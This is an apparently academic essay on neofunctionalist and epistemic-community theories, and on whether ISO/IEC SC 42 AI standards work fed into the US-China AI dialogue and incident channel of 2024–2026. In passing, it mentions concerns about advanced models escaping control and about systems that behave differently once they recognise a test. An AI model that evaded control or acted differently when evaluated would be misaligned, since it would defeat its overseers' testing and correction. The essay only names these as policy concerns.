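Cooperation is supposed to spread through spillover, which Haas explains in his part of *International Integration*, an encyclopedia entry by Haas, Hanreider and colleagues. A joint body gains new tasks when its main participants discover that they cannot achieve their original aims otherwise. They need not share a vision of the future, since each may just want to get the most out of the arrangement. In principle, this makes neofunctionalism a better theory than Mitrany's for cooperation between rivals.

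### Coal and steel

Haas (1958) developed the theory in *The Uniting of Europe* from a study of the European Coal and Steel Community. *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005), a survey of Haas's work, traces the Community to Jean Monnet, a French economic planner who wanted above all to remove the risk of another war between France and Germany. After more direct routes failed, he proposed integrating the two countries' coal and steel industries. A country needed both industries to fight a war, and both were in decline, which gave governments a reason to share the costs of adjustment.

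Six countries (Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) opened a common market for coal and steel in 1952. They also agreed on joint policies for competition, subsidies, cartels and investment. A central High Authority, which Monnet led, had modest powers of its own.

Functional spillover begins when cooperation in one area works poorly without cooperation in another. For example, governments remove tariffs so that a steelworks can buy coal from the cheapest mine in any member country. But the coal travels by rail, and each government still has its own transport policy. If a national railway charges extra to carry foreign coal, removing the tariff achieves little. The governments must then coordinate transport too, or accept that their common market does not work properly.

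Political spillover begins with people who stand to gain from integration. Once a central body makes decisions about steel, for example, steelmakers and their unions want to influence it, so they form associations with their counterparts abroad, and their ties with old allies at home weaken. If they find the common market useful, they press their own governments to extend it to related industries. Haas looked for such changes by comparing parties, trade associations and unions in 1952 with the same groups in 1957. Leon Lindberg, another early neofunctionalist, paid more attention to government officials. Thousands of them met in the working groups of the later European Economic Community (EEC), and Lindberg expected them to get used to looking for joint solutions.

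Cultivated spillover depends on the central body's staff, who want a larger role for their organisation. When governments disagree, these officials can propose a package in which each side gives way on one subject and gains on another. Haas called this "upgrading common interests", as opposed to settling for the least that everyone would accept. A package often covers more subjects than the original dispute, so the central body ends up with more to do.

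By 1958 the same six countries had created the EEC, which covered the economy as a whole, and Euratom, for nuclear energy. Haas traces Euratom partly to the Coal and Steel Community's inability to resolve a major fuel crisis. This fits the theory's prediction that members will respond to a joint body's failure by cooperating on more subjects.

This case is a poor test, however, because Haas derived the theory from it. The economist Richard Lipsey, who wrote the encyclopedia entry's part on economic unions, offered a rival explanation. He had little doubt that the main drive behind the Common Market came from people who wanted a political union. He added that economists estimated the gain from using resources more efficiently at about 1 per cent of national income. These estimates left out benefits such as larger-scale production, but they suggest that economic pressure alone would not have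 taken six governments so far.

Haas at first thought spillover was more or less automatic. He predicted that a European political community would form before the Treaty of Rome's 12-year transition ended in about 1970. None had formed by then, but Niemann and Schmitter point out that he had stopped making such predictions by the early 1960s.

### The International Labour Organization

Haas next studied the International Labour Organization (ILO), a body much more like SC 42. It writes labour standards for the whole world, and governments choose whether to ratify them. Its members included both the United States and the Soviet Union. Employers and workers have their own delegates alongside governments.

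In *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), Haas asked whether the practical work of such organisations was leading the world towards a system that would replace nation states. Ruggie and three co-authors, including Haas's son Peter, introduce the book's reissue (2008). Haas had planned to compare the ILO with the Food and Agriculture Organization, but the family went home early after Peter developed persistent bronchitis during a winter in Geneva, so the book covers only the ILO.

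Haas examined how far member states and staff agreed on the ILO's mission, and how independent its secretariat and executive head were of governments. He also coded the record of more than 40 years of labour conventions. The ILO had built up a meaningful body of labour law, but the conventions had produced "few of the predicted consequences", as Ruggie and colleagues put it. Workers, employers and governments did not share an ideology or material interests, so the secretariat had little room to lead. They could agree mainly on neutral technical services.

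An organisation with rivals among its members can therefore write standards for decades without cooperation spreading. This is a reason not to expect more from SC 42, which has no independent political leadership and no separate delegates for workers. The comparison is inexact because labour law was central to the dispute between capitalism and communism, while a data quality standard has no bearing on it. AI experts may find it easier to agree as a result, but if a subject matters less to governments, agreement on it also gives them less reason to cooperate on anything else.

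### Hoffmann's objection

In 1965 Charles de Gaulle, the French president, withdrew his ministers from the Council, the EEC's main decision-making body. The boycott, known as the empty chair crisis, paralysed the EEC into 1966 and stopped a planned move towards majority voting.

Stanley Hoffmann of Harvard thought the crisis showed that the nation state was still strong. In *Obstinate or Obsolete* (1966), he argued against the idea that integration was taking Europe beyond it. According to Ruggie, Hoffmann thought that de Gaulle's insistence on sovereignty was no fluke, and that success in low politics, such as coordinating economic policy, would hardly change how states behaved in high politics. Hoffmann had also argued in 1964 that pressures from outside Europe would divide its governments, because each would respond differently.

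Haas denied that the line between high and low politics was so clear, and expected Europeans to overcome it. But in a new preface to *The Uniting of Europe* in 1968, he admitted that he had neglected the wider world, and he added a role for a "dramatic political actor", a type that de Gaulle fits well. In 1975 he published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*, and the next year he argued that scholars should study global interdependence instead. By then he was also using the word "turbulence" for what happens when integration produces obvious winners and losers inside each country, and politicians can no longer leave it to officials.

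Haas may have given up on neofunctionalism too early. In the mid-1980s the European governments agreed on the Single European Act, which revived integration, and many of them later adopted the euro. Money is close to the centre of state sovereignty, so the euro is a serious problem for Hoffmann's view. Haas called the neofunctionalist tradition "no longer obsolescent" in his introduction to a new edition of *The Uniting of Europe*, published in 2004, shortly after his death.

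But Europe's recovery is weak evidence that the theory applies to the United States and China. Schmitter (2002), in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, notes that another international organisation handled Western Europe's external security. Members also trusted one another not to use force, so they worried less about who gained more (in Grieco's terms, their k was low). The United States and China have no such assurance, so Hoffmann's objection is stronger for them than it was for France and Germany.

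### What can happen instead of spillover

Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, thought the theory should explain failure as well as success. His 1970 article *A Revised Theory of Regional Integration* treats integration as a series of crises. In each crisis, governments reconsider how many subjects they handle jointly (scope) and how much authority the joint body has (level). *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s*, a seminar presentation by Stumpf (2010), sets out the resulting strategies.

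| Strategy | Subjects handled jointly | Authority of joint institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | More | More |
| Spill-around | More | About the same |
| Build-up | No new ones | More |
| Retrenchment | Fewer | More joint decision-making on those that remain |
| Muddle-about | More to discuss | Less |
| Spill-back | Fewer | Less |
| Encapsulation | Marginal changes | Marginal changes |

Spill-around usually means that governments set up several specialised organisations and keep control of each one. In build-up, they give an existing body more power but do not extend it to new fields. In retrenchment, they drop some subjects to cooperate more closely on the others. In spill-back, they cooperate on fewer subjects and less closely, possibly returning to where they started.

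Schmitter considers encapsulation the normal outcome. An encapsulated organisation provides a useful service, takes on no new tasks and leaves its members as sovereign as before. He thinks there are hundreds, if not thousands, of such bodies.

His explanation is almost the opposite of Mitrany's, because it holds that spillover requires governments to be moderately dissatisfied with the joint body. Governments that consider their returns fair have no reason to change anything. Moderately dissatisfied governments may seek more cooperation, for example by giving the joint body money to compensate those that gain least. Very dissatisfied governments are more likely to pull back.

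### Do the conditions hold in SC 42?

In Haas's theory, spillover can happen only where there are independent interest groups, a central body with some authority of its own, similar political systems and an expectation of gains.

American AI companies can campaign for more cooperation. They help settle the American position on SC 42 drafts, and the export rules were loosened largely because of pressure from companies and standards organisations. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to want common standards, but they need SAC's permission to take a proposal to ISO or IEC. They may lobby their government in private, but it is much harder to imagine them forming an association with American competitors to campaign openly against Chinese policy, as political spillover might require. Haas expected closed elites to be poor partners in integration because they find it hard to commit to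 an outside body without seeming to betray their own side.

SC 42 hardly has a central authority. Unlike those of most intergovernmental organisations, its members can pass a standard over the objections of the United States or China. But the standard is voluntary, and neither the chair nor the secretariat can offer a government anything outside standards work. They might trade a convenor's post for support on a draft, but they could not trade a draft for a change in chip controls, and cultivated spillover would need that kind of bargain to affect the wider rivalry.

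The American and Chinese political systems are different. Haas did not think integration required every member to be a democracy, and even expected totalitarian states with a common purpose to integrate well with each other. But he observed that organisations whose members have different parties, interest groups and institutions struggle to agree on anything but trivial matters. His example was the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which had members on both sides of the Cold War.

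SC 42 comes closest to meeting the condition of expected gains. Companies in both countries can save money by using common definitions and tests. These gains could shrink if China succeeds in building a closed-loop AI industry, or if trade restrictions close the markets where a common standard is useful.

Haas also thought spillover was most likely when the task was specific, economically important and impossible to finish without new powers. He considered standardising railway rolling stock probably too trivial. A glossary of AI terms looks trivial in the same sense, because experts can finish it without asking their governments for anything. A common safety test is more promising, since an exporter gains little from passing it if the other country's authorities won't accept the result.

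Political and cultivated spillover between the United States and China therefore look unlikely. Functional spillover is more plausible because it needs only a practical problem that both governments consider worth solving. But Niemann and Schmitter stress that such problems do not force anyone to act. Officials must be convinced that two subjects are connected, and rivals may prefer to live with the problem.

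### What each outcome would look like in AI standards

Suppose that SC 42 publishes a test for AI systems, and laboratories in both countries use it. American buyers reject certificates from Chinese laboratories because nobody they trust has inspected those laboratories, and Chinese buyers reject American certificates for the same reason. Exporters complain, so the two governments agree to recognise each other's laboratories and set up a joint body to inspect them. This would be functional spillover, because the original standard was not enough and the governments responded by cooperating on a new subject and giving a joint body new authority. To confirm it, researchers would need complaints or official papers from before the agreement that describe the problem.

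SC 42 has published many more documents since 2020, but this growth would not count as spillover, because the committee's remit had covered AI from the start and its standards remained voluntary. It fits better in Niemann's separate category for pressure to cooperate more within the same field, though shared interest explains it just as well.

To find political spillover, researchers would look for American and Chinese companies lobbying their governments for the same agreement, preferably through a common association. For cultivated spillover, they would look for a case where the officers of SC 42 or ISO's central staff proposed a wider deal than governments had planned and persuaded them to accept it.

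Spill-around is easier to achieve. The two governments might join one forum on AI agents, another on reporting accidents and a third on testing, without giving any of them power over its members. Schmitter considers this an attractive strategy because there are so many uncontroversial subjects. The forums could make an impressive list of joint initiatives while changing very little. But if China founded one forum and the United States another, each with its own allies, the growing number of forums would be a sign of rivalry.

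In build-up, both governments might agree to accept SC 42's existing standards in their regulations without giving the committee new subjects. In retrenchment, they might stop joint work on surveillance while making the standards on data quality binding.

Spill-back would involve withdrawing experts, abandoning joint projects and replacing international standards with national ones. The silence of American companies under the 2019 export controls was a partial and temporary case, since no committee had voted to reduce its work and the government later relaxed the rules. Haas's theory also allows for deliberate retreats, because he thought governments could learn from unintended consequences. A government that finds itself more dependent on a joint body may come to welcome this, or may decide its original aims were a mistake and back out. Haas saw little reason to think the second response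 less likely.

On Schmitter's account, SC 42 will most likely become encapsulated. American and Chinese experts would keep attending, companies would keep using the standards, and relations between the two governments would change little.

The revised versions of neofunctionalism are difficult to refute because they include a name for every outcome. Andrew Moravcsik, a prominent critic, complained that they had become too indeterminate to guide research. Schmitter's best answer is that the order of events can still prove him wrong. His explanation fails if an organisation's role grows without any earlier increase in tension, or if problems build up and nobody looks for a way round them. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore count as spillover only if people working on standards had first run into a problem that the agreement was meant to solve.

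## Whether AI standards work has led to cooperation between governments

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. SC 42 had been meeting for more than eight years by then, but the agreement would count as spillover from technical work only if standards work had helped to bring it about.

No public evidence has appeared that AI standards work led to cooperation between the American and Chinese governments. The two countries' leaders started their talks on AI in 2024 and restarted them in 2026, when finance and trade officials took over.

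| Event | Who started it | Who led it | Recorded part of standards bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42's first meeting, April 2018 | ISO and IEC's joint committee for information technology | The committee's American chair and secretariat | They ran it |
| Geneva talks, 14 May 2024 | Biden and Xi, at their November 2023 summit | White House and State Department; Chinese Foreign Ministry | None |
| First AI dialogue within trade consultations, New York, 20 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, at their May 2026 summit | US Treasury and Trade Representative; Vice Premier He Lifeng | None |
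| Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel, 25–26 September 2026 | The United States proposed the channel | Trump and Xi | None |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | The leaders, during a regional summit | Trump and Xi | None |

### Geneva, May 2024

Both governments traced the Geneva meeting to the summit that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping held near San Francisco. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry described the meeting as a way to carry out what the leaders had agreed there. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) also traces the meeting to the summit.

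The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent diplomats and officials from five other state and party bodies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Neither government listed ANSI, SAC or anyone from SC 42 in its delegation. But NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, and CESI, which supports China's work in SC 42, belongs to the industry ministry. Standards experts could therefore have briefed both delegations, though neither government reported that they did.

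AP's *China and US envoys will hold first top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024) predicted that the envoys would discuss ways to set shared standards for managing AI's risks. After the talks, China offered to help form a "widely accepted global framework and standards for AI governance", according to a translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs. In the same passage China called for the United Nations to take the lead, so by "standards" it probably meant principles for governments rather than ISO documents. The American statement referred only to building "global consensus".

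The United States and China issued no joint text after the Geneva talks. The United States complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and China complained about American restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, another newsletter, attributes this statement to the Geneva talks.

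Nothing on record links the leaders' 2024 statement about who may order a nuclear strike to SC 42's Chinese-edited document on the controllability of AI systems, which came out the same year. The committee's document is about engineering, and the leaders could have reached their position without any help from a standards committee.

### How AI moved into the trade talks

Official AI talks then stopped for two years, while SC 42 kept holding plenaries. The talks resumed because Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. After the visit, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two heads of state had agreed on an AI dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

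Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different purpose in an interview that Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces. He said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He had just mentioned the sudden jump in capability of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. A Chinese foreign policy institute also cited Mythos in an essay published during Trump's visit. Alarm about new models therefore plausibly explains the timing of the dialogue, and does so better than anything happening in SC 42.

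Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) reports that diplomats and science officials had prepared the Geneva talks, but by 2026 the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating AI. The negotiators already met often and had the steadiest line of communication. The possible agenda had also narrowed to three dangers: advanced models failing or escaping control, autonomous weapons behaving unpredictably, and terrorists or criminals using openly available models for large attacks.

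The first session took place in New York on 20 September, when Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's Commerce Ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026).

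If cooperation spread to AI from another field, trade is the more likely source. The trade negotiators already had a working channel, and their governments added AI to it. This is still not a clear case of functional spillover, which would require the trade talks to have run into difficulty because the two governments were not discussing AI. Greer said that export controls on advanced chips were not on the agenda for the AI talks, according to Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). The negotiators had therefore left out the part of AI policy that causes the most trouble in trade.

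### The incident channel and the missing definitions

Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the channel during Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. The two governments published almost identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The main difference is that the White House called the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it "AI".

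The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) kept "AI" throughout. SC 42 has published an agreed vocabulary for the field, but the two governments used different names for the field itself. Trump changed the word because he disliked it, so the difference shows little about whether the governments understand each other. It does show that an agreed technical term has little influence when a president wants another one.

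The lack of a public definition of "incident" matters more in practice. A company's chatbot giving dangerous advice, an AI agent breaking into a foreign bank and a military system misreading a radar signal might all count as incidents, or only the last two might. Berkowitz noted in September that the threshold was unclear. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

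Several people outside government have suggested work that standards experts could help with. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommended that the two governments develop shared definitions and categories of AI incidents, and include technical officials and industry representatives in the dialogue's subgroups. They modeled the dialogue on an existing arrangement in which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation and a dialogue on terminology.

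James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told a Brookings Institution panel in October that standards, principles and guidelines were a more realistic subject than arms control. At the same event Matt Sheehan, whose work on Chinese standards strategy is discussed above, suggested exchanges on how to test systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports both remarks. Both are proposals for the dialogue, so they are not evidence that it had taken up standards.

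Testing is the most promising overlap. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Singapore that April, SC 42 had discussed a proposed standard for testing generative AI, so officials and committee experts were working on the same problem. But officials can describe their own testing methods to each other without adopting a common one, and reports of Bessent's speech mention no standards body. A decision to use an SC 42 test in both countries would be much stronger evidence that standards work had led to cooperation.

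### Shenzhen, and the restrictions that preceded it

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, relies on his word and quotes no Chinese official on the point.

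Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions" and "no major military operation". The later, narrower wording could leave each country free to let a drone choose its own target in a small engagement. Even the broader wording contains no common test or standard. Until both governments publish a text, the agreement is best treated as an American account of a conversation.

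Several American decisions that autumn worked against cooperation with China. The Homeland Security Department ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, and remove them from their computer systems. The Energy Department described the order in a notice of 27 October, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese organisations can rent computing power.

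Trump has been reluctant to accept limits on AI and has rejected calls to slow its development on the grounds that China might catch up. In May he told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other", though he also said he wanted some.

These events count against the claim that technical cooperation was softening the rivalry, but less so against a narrow version of spillover, because Haas never expected cooperation on one subject to end disputes on all others. Governments can exchange warnings about accidents while each tries to stay ahead of the other. Bessent made this distinction when he said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition.

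The restrictions also left room for business. Microsoft was still offering a DeepSeek model to its cloud customers despite the ban on federal use, and in January the Commerce Department had said it would consider licences for some advanced chips case by case.

RSIS (2024), a Singapore research institute, argued after Geneva that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the state of the wider relationship. Events in autumn 2026 support a weaker version of this claim, since the leaders met despite the new chip restrictions but AI remained a difficult subject. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen as saying that both sides might want to begin with something easier, to build trust. This reasoning resembles Mitrany's, but Chen's example of an easy subject was farm trade, and he listed AI among the hard ones.

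### Did the leaders need the engineers?

The leaders' interests explain the timing best. SC 42 met regularly from 2018 onwards, while government talks began in 2024, stopped, and resumed in 2026. The committee's roughly constant activity cannot by itself explain why the talks started and stopped. Both rounds of talks followed a summit, which can explain the timing. In November, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik, Bessent said that work on the new dialogue had begun on Trump's instructions.

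An incident channel also fits the simple account of shared interest. If a malfunctioning American model damaged a Chinese power station, both governments would want to avoid mistaking the accident for an attack. They can see the value of a phone call without trusting each other or sharing a common standard. At the Washington summit they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and they did not need an AI standards committee to do so.

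There are two reasons for caution. Chinese official statements routinely credit the heads of state, and might do so even if an engineer had first suggested the idea. Leaders may also agree to a dialogue mainly to have something to announce. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank that the Fudan researchers cite, took this view of American and Chinese technology talks before the Beijing summit. If it is right, there is less cooperation for any theory to explain.

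A weaker claim is that technical work made the talks easier once leaders wanted them. Experts from both countries had already argued about controllability, testing and risk, and officials could have borrowed their terms or asked them for advice. This is possible because the Commerce Department and China's industry ministry were both present in Geneva. But the named leaders of the 2026 talks were further from standards work than those ministries, and seven weeks after agreeing to report incidents, the governments still had no public definition of one. Committee work may have helped in ways that were never made public, but no contact between the experts and the negotiators is known, so the explanation rests so far on the overlap in the subjects they discussed.

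Cooperation also widened among companies and technical bodies without extending to the governments' dispute, a pattern that looks like spill-around. In October the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, announced new shared software projects, including one from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. That month Qualcomm and Huawei announced that they would license patents to each other in fields including AI. At a conference in Wuzhen in November, Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an ITU initiative on trust and identity for AI agents, said Chinese and American companies could work with European partners on agent protocols. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has an interest in presenting such examples together, but the foundation and the two companies announced the first two themselves.

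Schmitter used "spill-around" for bodies that governments set up, so it fits the diplomacy better than the companies' projects. By November the two governments had a Board of Trade, an AI dialogue and an agreement to create an incident channel, but nothing in the published terms gave any of these authority over either country. They grew out of the trade talks and the summits, so if this was spill-around, it started outside the standards committees.

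The first and third explanations are compatible, and together they account for most of the known facts. Leaders opened a channel for their own reasons, while engineers and companies extended their cooperation separately. The second could still turn out to be partly true.

### Records that could show a link

SC 42 met before the governments talked, but this does not show that its work led to the talks, because thousands of other committees had also met by then. Researchers would need evidence that someone carried an idea, a text or a complaint from standards work into the negotiations.

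Full delegation lists for New York and later rounds would show whether anyone from NIST, CESI or SC 42 took part. Briefing papers would be more useful, because officials can draw on a standard without inviting its editors. Researchers could use American freedom of information law to request correspondence between NIST, the Treasury and the Trade Representative from the months before September 2026. Chinese documents are much less likely to become public, so researchers would have to rely on interviews instead. An interviewer should ask officials where the idea for the channel came from before mentioning standards, since people readily agree that their colleagues' work was helpful.

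Company records could test for political spillover. The evidence would be letters, sent before the American proposal of September 2026, in which American and Chinese firms told their governments that they could not use a common standard without an agreement on incidents. Successive drafts of the channel's rules would be the best record of technical influence. A definition of "incident" that matched an SC 42 text word for word would show that negotiators had used the committee's work, though not that they had opened the talks because of it.

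## Epistemic communities: how experts are supposed to change policy

According to the theory of epistemic communities, experts can change what leaders want, not just supply the wording for an agreement leaders have already decided to make.

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal International Organization, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members may come from several disciplines, but they share four things. The first is a set of principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act. The second is a set of causal beliefs about where a problem comes from and which policies would help. The third is a set of tests of validity, the criteria by which they judge evidence. The fourth is a common policy enterprise,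 a set of practices they direct at the problem, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result.

Haas's own case in the special issue was the ozone layer. Atmospheric scientists wanted to protect people from ultraviolet radiation, and they thought CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that blocks it. They judged the evidence by the methods of atmospheric science and pressed governments to restrict the gases.

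Ernst Haas thought that such experts also relied on tests of reality from outside their own group. His son Peter doubted that universal tests of validity existed and settled for the group's internal ones. Under Peter's theory, a community can therefore be influential and wrong, because the theory deals with the political effect of the community's advice rather than its accuracy.

### Experts who do not qualify

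Most groups of experts are not epistemic communities. Haas separates them from other groups by asking which beliefs the members share.

| Group | Shared causal beliefs | Shared principled beliefs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Yes | Yes | Keynesian economists working on a common set of policies |
| Profession | Yes | No | Economists as a whole |
| Interest group or social movement | No | Yes | Managers of whaling companies; environmental campaigners |
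| Legislature or government agency | No | No | A ministry defending its budget |

Economists have similar training and methods, but some want to reduce inequality and others want a smaller state. Keynesians agree enough on theory and aims to push for the same policies. A ministry may employ many Keynesians, but Haas expects its officials to act mainly to protect its mission and budget.

Whale scientists, whaling companies and environmentalists all tried to influence the rules on whaling. Haas thinks that members of an epistemic community, unlike an interest group, would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs. An interest group would look for another argument. This test is demanding, because many scientists defend a theory long after the evidence has turned against it, but it is useful because it depends on what people do when the evidence contradicts them.

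Members of an epistemic community do not have to live in different countries or meet regularly. But Haas says that people in several countries who pursue a common policy without a material interest in it are probably part of a transnational community. Such a community is harder to detect in AI standards because companies have a large material interest in them.

### From uncertainty to policy

The process starts with uncertainty about how something in the physical or social world works. Spies may find out what a rival government intends, but they can't reduce this kind of uncertainty. In the 1980s, for example, a minister deciding whether to ban CFCs had to know whether they could damage the ozone layer, and whether a ban would achieve anything if other countries went on making them.

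Leaders often do not realise how little they understand until a crisis forces them to look for help. Haas argues that a crisis makes them more open to new ideas because they can no longer tell which policy will keep them in power or who their allies will be, and because their usual procedures may stop working. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves by publishing an alarming result.

Experts then interpret the problem by explaining its causes and its links to other problems, and by ruling out some of the options. This can change a government's idea of its own interests. For example, a government has no reason to want to save the ozone layer until it learns that the layer is in danger. In Haas's theory, experts help leaders work out what their payoffs are, whereas each side in the bargaining games discussed earlier knows its payoffs from the start.

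Governments can easily forget good advice once a crisis ends, so experts need institutional posts to have lasting influence. Members of the community join regulators, ministries, advisory committees and the staffs of international organisations, where they can make their views part of routine policy. If people with the same beliefs hold such posts in several countries, those countries' policies should become more alike. Haas thinks the resulting cooperation can continue even after the balance of power that first supported it has changed.

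Policies do not always converge on cooperation. When governments tried to coordinate policy on international commodities, new research led experts to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

Haas disagreed with Mitrany about politics, pointing to earlier studies in which governments were no more willing to give up autonomy on technical subjects than on security. He was also interested in how policymakers reason, whereas functionalists had hoped that technical staff would transfer their loyalty to an international authority. An expert can therefore belong to an epistemic community and remain loyal to their own country, so the theory fits rival powers better than Mitrany's does.

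### Cleaning up the Mediterranean

Haas first tested these ideas on the Mediterranean Action Plan, which coastal governments adopted in 1975 under the United Nations Environment Programme. The participants included Israel and several Arab states, and Greece and Turkey, so this too was technical cooperation between rivals. Protocols in 1976 dealt with dumping at sea and with oil spills and other emergencies. A later protocol covered pollution from land, which was more expensive to control because doing so affected factories and sewers.

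In *Do regimes matter?*, Haas (1989) found that the Mediterranean Action Plan gave power to a group of ecologists and marine scientists, who then changed their own governments' policies. They thought the sea needed protection from many pollutants at once, including those that rivers carried from inland. The UN programme paid for research and equipment, which raised their standing at home.

The most striking cases are Algeria and Egypt, where scientists from the network gained positions in or close to the new environmental administration and both governments came to support stronger pollution controls. Algeria had at first treated such controls as a threat to its industrial development. Governments did less where the network's scientists held no such positions. The scientists also worked together across borders to promote stricter and broader rules for the whole region.

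Governments first created an international programme, which strengthened the experts, who then changed policy. If SC 42 worked the same way, taking part would give American and Chinese engineers more influence at home than they had when they joined.

Governments that already cared about pollution may have been more likely to appoint ecologists, in which case the change in policy led to the appointments. Algeria's earlier opposition makes this less likely there, but a government can also change its mind for economic reasons. Haas also notes that natural scientists outside the network formed alliances with it while sharing only some of its beliefs, so it is hard to say how much of the result was due to the community itself. Finally, pollution gave the coastal states little reason to worry about military advantage, so testing the theory where states do have that worry requires a case like nuclear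 weapons.

### How an American idea about missiles reached Moscow

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) traces the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to a group of American scientists and strategists. Some worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the air force, and others were physicists who advised the president. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories instead of experience.

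The community's central idea was that a defence against missiles could make both countries less safe. If the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, neither would gain by attacking first. Now suppose one of them built a defence that could not stop a full attack but might stop the few missiles the other had left after a first strike. The other country would have a new reason to fear such a strike, and might build more missiles or, in a crisis, launch the ones it had before they were destroyed. On this reasoning, both countries should agree to limit their defences.

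The idea had several sources. At RAND, the mathematician Albert Wohlstetter studied how vulnerable bombers and missiles were to attack. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out how two enemies could take reciprocal steps to make war less likely. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who advised the White House, concluded from a study of civil defence that the United States could not really protect its people in a global nuclear war. Many senior officers found the theories odd because they seemed to imply that American forces should perhaps not aim at Soviet ones.

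Soviet leaders were not easily persuaded. According to an account Adler quotes, Western participants in early East-West talks often expected to convince the other side by logical argument. At a 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued against missile defence to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected the argument. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting each to two defended sites.

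According to Adler, the American government used the community's ideas as its basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the treaty put them into practice. The ideas came from one national group and a rival government later accepted them, so experts from the two countries did not need to form a single community first.

This is the most encouraging precedent for American and Chinese cooperation, because the subject bore so directly on state survival. It does not prove that the experts caused the treaty. Missile defences were expensive and might not have worked, so both governments had reason to limit them without accepting the whole theory. The Soviet Union may also have wanted to hold back a more advanced American system. The best evidence for Adler's account is the form of the agreement, since two governments that only wanted to save money could have started by limiting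 offensive missiles. The treaty lasted for 30 years, but even very successful experts had not protected their idea from politics, and the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Did the experts persuade anyone?

Governments choose their advisers, which makes the advisers' influence hard to measure. A leader who has already decided on a policy can look for experts who support it and blame them later if it fails. Haas accepts that this happens, but replies that experts recruited for political reasons may still lead a government towards goals it did not have at the start.

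His proposed test is laborious but fair. A researcher identifies the community's members, records their beliefs from early publications and testimony, and follows what they did. The researcher then looks for credible policies that the government would have adopted without the community, and compares countries and periods in which it was active with those in which it was not. The ozone case offers another sort of evidence, because atmospheric scientists employed by a company kept to their conclusions even though these went against the company's immediate economic needs.

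Knowledge alone cannot determine policy. Haas himself cites research on how Britain and the United States reacted differently to the same evidence about the cancer risk of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. He suggests that experts' access to official posts may matter as much as their agreement.

Experts also have to win negotiations. In *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, a commentary in the same special issue, Sebenius (1992) complains that scholars tend to ask only whether states cooperate, and so overlook who gains most and how much better both sides could have done. He treats an epistemic community as a coalition of believers, whose members care more about getting their policy adopted than about material gain. Like any coalition, it needs allies and must outmanoeuvre people who could block the deal.

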